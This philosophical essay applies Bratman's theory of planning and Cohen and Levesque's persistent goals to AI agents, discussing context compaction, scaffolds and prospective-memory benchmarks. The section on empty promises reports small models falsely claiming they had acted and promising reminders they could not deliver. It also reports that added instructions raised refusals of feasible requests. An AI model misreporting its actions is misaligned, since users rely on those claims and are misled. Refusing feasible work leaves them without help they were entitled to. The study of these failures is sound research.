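Bratman gives the example of planning to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. He still has to work out how to reach the airport. He has arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he can't take the afternoon limousine, whatever it costs. That leaves a cab or a bus, and he chooses between them by weighing speed against price. Bratman calls the way earlier plans rule out options a filter of admissibility.

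Two norms produce these effects. A person's plans must be consistent with each other and with her beliefs. They must also be means-end coherent, so she has to settle on the means in time to use them. Desires are less constrained, since someone can want to spend Sunday in both Paris and San Francisco but can't rationally intend to do both.

People also tend not to reconsider their intentions. A person who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert may find on arrival that the tickets cost more than she expected. Normally she goes in anyway, even if she would have chosen the concert had she known the price, because reconsidering would take time and might upset her other plans for the evening. But she has to think again if she learns that she can't get in, or if changing her plan would obviously be worth the trouble.

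People rarely deliberate about whether to reconsider a plan. Bratman thinks that habits usually decide this, and that such a habit is reasonable if it serves the person well enough in the long run. So if training has given an AI agent a habit of sticking to its decisions, that habit can still count as part of planning even though it is a learned routine.

In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), Bratman compares governing one's own conduct over time to two people acting together, each intending that they succeed partly through the other's intention. Someone who decides in the morning how to answer a question at an evening interview expects to act on that intention, and in the evening she sees herself as carrying out the morning's decision. Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, torn between caring for his mother and joining the Free French, could switch back and forth and act on one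 of his values each time, but on Bratman's account the switching makes him less self-governing. A law student who moves from criminal law to tort law has more continuity because she keeps her overall plan to earn the degree.

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque formalized part of this theory in logic in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), partly to provide specifications for artificial agents. In their account, an agent has a persistent goal *p* if it believes that *p* is not yet true, wants *p* to become true, and keeps wanting this at least until it believes that *p* is true or never will be. A weaker version also lets the agent drop the goal when the reason for the goal no longer holds.

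### What finishing a long task requires

| Feature | What finishing a long task implies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Settling later conduct in advance | No evidence either way | An agent that chooses each step afresh can finish |
| Filling in a partial plan | Likely | Large programs usually need a design before the details, but some long jobs are a series of repairs |
| Consistency and means-end coherence | Necessary in the finished work | Clashing parts or missing pieces make the task fail |
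| Filtering out incompatible options | No evidence either way | The agent can try such options and let the tests reject them |
| Resisting reconsideration | Likely | An agent that keeps changing its design may run out of time |
| Keeping the overall goal until it is achieved | Necessary, at least by returning to it | Otherwise the work stays unfinished |
| Dropping a goal that is impossible | No evidence either way | A successful run never has to do this |

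The norms apply to a planner while the plan is still incomplete, but a test checks only the finished work. An agent that forgets for three hours that it needs a script to convert the old data, and writes one only when a test fails, still passes in the end, even though it was means-end incoherent for those three hours.

Resisting reconsideration is more likely to matter, because an agent that keeps changing its mind may never finish. Suppose an agent chooses between two designs that look about equally good, then reconsiders at ten points, with a 90% chance of keeping its choice each time. It will get through all ten without switching in only 35% of runs (0.9^10). But an agent that reconsiders at every step and always reaches the same answer can produce the same program as one that never reconsiders.

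To tell these two apart, a tester needs a case in which deciding afresh would lead to a different choice. The tester could let an agent choose a software library and then, before it writes any code, let it find out that a rival library is slightly faster. An agent that decides everything afresh should switch, while a planner in Bratman's sense will often keep its choice. The agent has to learn about the rival before it starts coding, because after hours of work switching would mean rewriting code, and even a fresh decision would favor the old library. The tester should also include a much faster rival, to catch agents that keep their choice even when they have good reason to switch.

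Under Cohen and Levesque's theory, failed runs need closer examination than successful ones. An agent with a persistent goal may stop when it believes that the goal is impossible or that it has finished. The systems in the formal puzzles rarely recognised impossible tasks. In half of o1's sampled failures on METR's tasks, it abandoned the task early. If o1 wrongly believed it had finished, it kept its commitment but failed to check its work. If it stopped without either belief, it didn't have a persistent goal.

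### A decision lost in a summary

Suppose an agent has to write a billing program that would take a skilled person eight hours. Early on, it decides that when a bill doesn't divide evenly, the first payer will cover the odd cent, so three people who share a $100 bill owe $33.34, $33.33 and $33.33. It writes the invoice module this way. Halfway through, the scaffold has the model replace the record of its work with a summary, a step engineers call compaction.

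*AutoCompact* (2026) describes a design in which a summary replaces the earlier history but the original task stays unchanged. The agent therefore keeps its assignment but can lose any of its own decisions. The summaries in *RECAP* (2026) cover current progress, key observations and a possible next step, so they could easily omit a rule for later modules. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), scaffolds that summarise at fixed intervals often do so in the middle of a subgoal and erase information the model still needs. In longer runs, later summaries condense earlier ones, so the rule would have to survive each one.

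After the summary, the agent writes the refund module. If the summary includes the rule, the agent may follow it or change it for a good reason, such as learning that the bank requires a separate line for odd cents. Both outcomes fit Bratman's theory. If the summary leaves the rule out, the agent may round every share to $33.33 and lose a cent on each such refund. It has then dropped its decision without reconsidering it. In Cohen and Levesque's terms, it had no persistent goal of using the rule throughout the program, because it stopped pursuing that goal without believing that the goal had been achieved or was impossible.

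The hardest case is an agent that no longer has the rule but reads the invoice module and copies the method it finds there. Its work is consistent with its earlier decision, but it would probably copy the method from a stranger's code too. Under Bratman's 2017 account, this consistency is not enough, because the later agent must be following through on its own earlier decision.

All of these runs could get the same score. The lost cents won't show up if every test uses bills that divide evenly. If one test splits $100 three ways, the agent sees the failure, finds the rule in the invoice module and fixes the refunds in a few minutes. Its final program may be identical to one written by an agent that followed the rule throughout.

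A tester could learn more by copying the run at the halfway point and giving each copy a different summary. One summary would keep the rule, another would omit it, and a third would change it to give the odd cent to the last payer. An agent that follows the third summary without noticing that it contradicts the invoice module is relying on the summary to stick to its plans. An agent that notices the conflict and works out which rule to keep is treating its plans as needing to be consistent with each other.

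### Whether the scaffold supplies the constancy

A language model's weights normally stay fixed during a run, so what it knows about the run comes from the context the scaffold gives it, which includes the task at every step. Critics can therefore argue that the prompt keeps the work on course and that the model itself isn't steadfast. This extends Christiano's point about instructions that stay in the context. Bratman's example of Ulysses supports their argument. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast so that he can't steer toward the sirens. He manages his future conduct successfully, but he isn't governing himself while the rope holds him. Unlike Ulysses, an AI agent didn't even choose the constraint that keeps it on course.

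One reply is that people use reminders too. Someone who writes a dentist's appointment in a diary and doesn't think of it again until Thursday morning still intended to go. This reply works best for decisions the agent wrote down itself, such as the rule for odd cents. It also partly applies to the assignment, since employees pursue goals their managers set. But people have many intentions they never write down, and a diary's owner decides when to check it. Without its context, a model has no intention to finish this program, and the scaffold supplies the text whether or not the model would have looked for it.

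Andy Clark and David Chalmers offer a stronger reply in their 1998 paper "The Extended Mind". Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there, while Inga, whose memory is unimpaired, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the address before he looked, just as Inga did, because the notebook works as his memory. It does so on the conditions that he always carries it, can consult it easily and trusts what it contains. An agent's context meets these conditions at least as well, because the model reads it before every action.

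The model might obey any line that a stranger slipped into its context, but a prankster could fool Otto the same way by writing in his notebook. A more important difference is that Otto has aims that don't depend on the notebook. He would still want to see the museum if he lost the notebook. Without its context, the model keeps its skills and general tendencies but has no wish to finish the billing program.

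The address in Otto's notebook only has to be there when he looks it up, but an intention also has to exclude rival options and resist being reopened. Whether a written intention does this depends on how its reader treats it. A tester could give a model the same design with one of two labels, "we decided on this" or "somebody suggested this", and then offer a slightly better design. If the model kept the original design longer when it was labelled a decision, its training would have taught it to treat decisions as commitments. The scaffold couldn't explain the difference, because it would repeat both labels equally often.

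Language models learn to imitate human writing, so text that sounds goal-directed is weak evidence that they have goals. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) therefore looks inside the model for a state that represents a subgoal in coding tasks and stays the same across different ways of writing the code. Finding one would show that the model represents the subgoal itself as well as the words that state it, though the state might still depend on the prompt.

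Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini avoid the problem by counting the scaffold as part of the agent. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), they grant that a language model alone can't form memories or carry out long-term plans, but they argue that a model in the right architecture makes a "full-fledged planning agent". The architecture keeps the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations in text files and determines how the model uses each file to choose what to do. On their view, a sentence in the plan file is a plan because of its role in those choices.

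Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents ran on GPT-3.5. Each day, a resident used its memories and goals to plan the next day, and it could revise the plan as events occurred. One resident, whose goal was to give a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like and used their answers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this behavior would be hard to explain without the goal, and that most leading theories of belief and desire therefore imply that the resident had both.

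This is a good answer to the objection that only the prompt is constant, because the prompt is part of the system that plans. It doesn't show that the system plans in Bratman's full sense. The residents' plans settle what they will do and guide their actions, but nothing in this description makes a plan hard to reopen. If a resident who had agreed to come to the party were invited elsewhere for the same hour, the model would probably have to decide on the spot whether the resident should still come. A scaffold could instead reject any new plan that clashed with an existing one, which would give the system a filter of admissibility without changing the model.

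If the Smallville residents are planning agents, then planning agency doesn't depend on the ability to complete long tasks, since the residents ran on GPT-3.5, which was far weaker at long tasks than current models.

### Delayed intentions

An agent that intends to do something on Thursday has to remember to do it when Thursday comes. Psychologists call this ability prospective memory, and researchers began testing language models for it in 2026. METR's tasks seldom require it, because little happens in them until the agent acts.

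*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) put eight models through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the model chose an everyday activity and decided whether any pending task was due, such as taking asthma medication at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opened. It could see the time, its email and other information only if it asked. The researchers scored 81 tasks using F1, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of due actions a model took, FP the number it took that weren't due, and FN the number of due actions it missed.

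Each model ran in eight setups. In one, it kept a ledger of pending tasks and updated it at every step. Others gave it periodic reminders to check for new information. The table shows results for four setups, combined across the models.

| Setup | Mean F1 | Tasks set on an earlier day, done | Tasks with changed instructions, done | Actions that weren't due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 60.0% | 44.6% | 37.5% | 199 |
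| To-do ledger | 62.8% | 37.5% | 41.7% | 134 |
| Reminders the agent could switch on | 65.1% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 178 |
| Automatic reminders every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 35.7% | 47.2% | 489 |

The abstract attributes the 65.1% to GPT-5.4, but it is the mean for all eight models. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that setup.

The ledger cut the number of wrongly timed actions by a third but raised the mean F1 by less than three points, which suggests that repeating an intention is not enough to make an agent keep it. On tasks from an earlier day, the eight models completed 21 of 56 attempts with the ledger and 25 without it, but this difference means little because there were only seven such tasks. All the models faced the same simulated week, so a different week might also give different rankings.

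The agents did worst when they had to check for a cue themselves. No setup reached 17% on tasks whose cue was hidden somewhere other than the clock. For Bratman, an intention normally controls conduct once the person sees that the time has come, but these agents often didn't check whether it had. Ferreira (2026) makes a related theoretical point in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, that a lasting intention doesn't determine when an agent should act on it. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) has since tested a purpose-built system, PRO-MEMORY, on PM-Bench, so the July results may no longer be the best.

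*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tests whether models act on information that nobody asked them to remember. For example, a user mentions that his cello is in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other things and later writes that he has arrived. The model should remind him about the cello. With high reasoning, GPT-5.2 gave the right warning 98.2% of the time in simple cases and 91.6% when the last message also contained another request.

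In some versions of these conversations, an intervening event made the warning unnecessary, such as the user turning a security setting back on. GPT-5.2 correctly stayed silent in only 43.9% of these cases. GPT-4o did so in 82.7%, but it gave only 62.9% of the simple warnings. Cohen and Levesque's conditions also specify when an agent may drop a goal, and GPT-5.2 often seemed to miss that moment. *Proactive AI* (2026), which discusses both theories, says that acting in the future takes persistence and the ability to revise. The test is indirect, though, because the models never said they would remind anyone.

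Leading models usually remembered the earlier information but became less likely to act on it unprompted as the context grew. When Zhang and colleagues asked about it directly, the models answered correctly about 98% of the time, even with 100,000 tokens of context. With 40,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 gave 92.6% of the simple warnings and 78.3% of those that competed with another request. This is a problem for using Otto as a model of intention, because an agent can have the right entry in its notebook and still fail to use it at the right moment.

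### Promises an agent can't keep

A chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" may have no way to run again unless the user writes to it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied such promises by giving four small open models 293 requests, such as reminding someone to pay rent or remembering an allergy for next time. The models were tested in five setups. One had no tools, one had basic tools such as a calculator, and the other three each added one way to follow up, which was a scheduler, a memory, or a means of passing the request to a person.

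With no tools and no information about when it would run, the average model failed on 45.9% of requests. In 37.2% of responses it made a promise that nothing could carry out, and in 8.7% it claimed to have done something it hadn't. The automatic checker sometimes counted an honest refusal or a clarifying question as a failure, but the failure rate is still at least 31.5% after excluding all such errors. About half the requests came from templates, and these produced more failures than requests from real users.

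If a promise expresses an intention, Bratman's two norms describe these failures fairly well. A person can't rationally intend to do something she believes she can't do. The models might not have known that they couldn't send reminders, so Tang and colleagues added a short paragraph to the prompt explaining that they ran only when the user wrote. The failure rate fell to 25.0%. Assuming the models believed what they had just read in the prompt, most of the remaining failures look like promises inconsistent with their beliefs.

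Models with access to a scheduler could keep a promise by calling it. In 7.6% of cases where this call was necessary, a model made a promise but neither called the scheduler nor asked for missing details. This looks like means-end incoherence, since the model stated an end but didn't take an available and necessary means to it. Telling the model when it would run didn't reduce these failures.

Two stronger fixes worked better when the models had no tools. Instructing the models never to promise anything without arranging it cut the failure rate by 40.6 percentage points, and having them rewrite the replies that the checker flagged cut it by 42.5. When a scheduler was available, the instructions raised the refusal rate for requests the models could have fulfilled by 8.8 percentage points, and neither fix reliably made the models call the scheduler.

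OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed on only 4.4% of requests without tools and never falsely claimed to have acted. It usually said it couldn't do what the user asked. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge and ran on different settings, but the result suggests that more capable models make fewer empty promises. Whether a promise can be kept also depends on the product around the model, so a workable plan in one app might be impossible to carry out in another.

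### Agents that aren't planners in Bratman's sense

One response is that Bratman describes only one kind of agency. He often writes of "agents like us", who have limited resources and a strong need to coordinate. A simpler agent could pursue a goal without making partial plans, ruling out options that conflict with them or resisting reconsideration. So an AI agent could fail his test and still have a simpler kind of agency.

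Some of Bratman's requirements are also controversial. Bratman (2016) himself asks why plans should be subject to norms that desires aren't. Ferrero asks whether rationality constrains how a person's intentions fit together across time, and Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, argues that plans need to be flexible as well as stable. If rationality imposes no constraints across time, an agent can reopen every question at every step without being irrational, though it still isn't a planner in Bratman's sense. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* points out that Bratman requires more than taking a clearly necessary means or giving up the goal. An agent that finishes long tasks seems to meet that minimal requirement most of the time.

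Whether AI agents need more than this depends partly on how many tokens deliberation uses. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, one coding model averages 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on a software benchmark, or about 52,000 tokens per turn. Spending another 1,000 tokens per turn on reconsidering the design would hardly change that total. But if this reasoning stayed in the context, it would add 154,000 tokens by the end, and the scaffold would have to summarise sooner. An agent can therefore easily reconsider its design at any one step, but not at every step.

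Engineers face a related choice about how many steps an agent should commit to before it checks its surroundings again. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) studies this in small text-based worlds that the agent can only partly see. If the agent commits to many steps, a wrong assumption can make its actions fail, but committing to fewer steps takes more calls to the model. The researchers recommend long commitments in familiar, low-stakes settings and short ones in unfamiliar, high-stakes settings.

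Bratman suggested in 1992 that AI designers could follow a different standard from people. In his example, the toxin puzzle, a billionaire pays a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, really intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes only temporary sickness, and the money arrives before the time to drink it. By the afternoon, a reflective person has no reason to drink, and knowing this in advance makes the intention hard to form. A designer could build a machine that always carries out these plans, if such machines do better overall. On this view, a habit of sticking to plans can be right for a machine even if the machine could never justify the habit by its own reasoning.

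Coordination may be the best reason to want AI agents to be planners in Bratman's sense. He notes that people are more willing to arrange a lunch with someone who tends to keep such plans. Likewise, a programmer can start on a refund page before an agent finishes the refund module only if she can rely on the agent to keep its rule about the odd cent, or to tell her when the rule changes.
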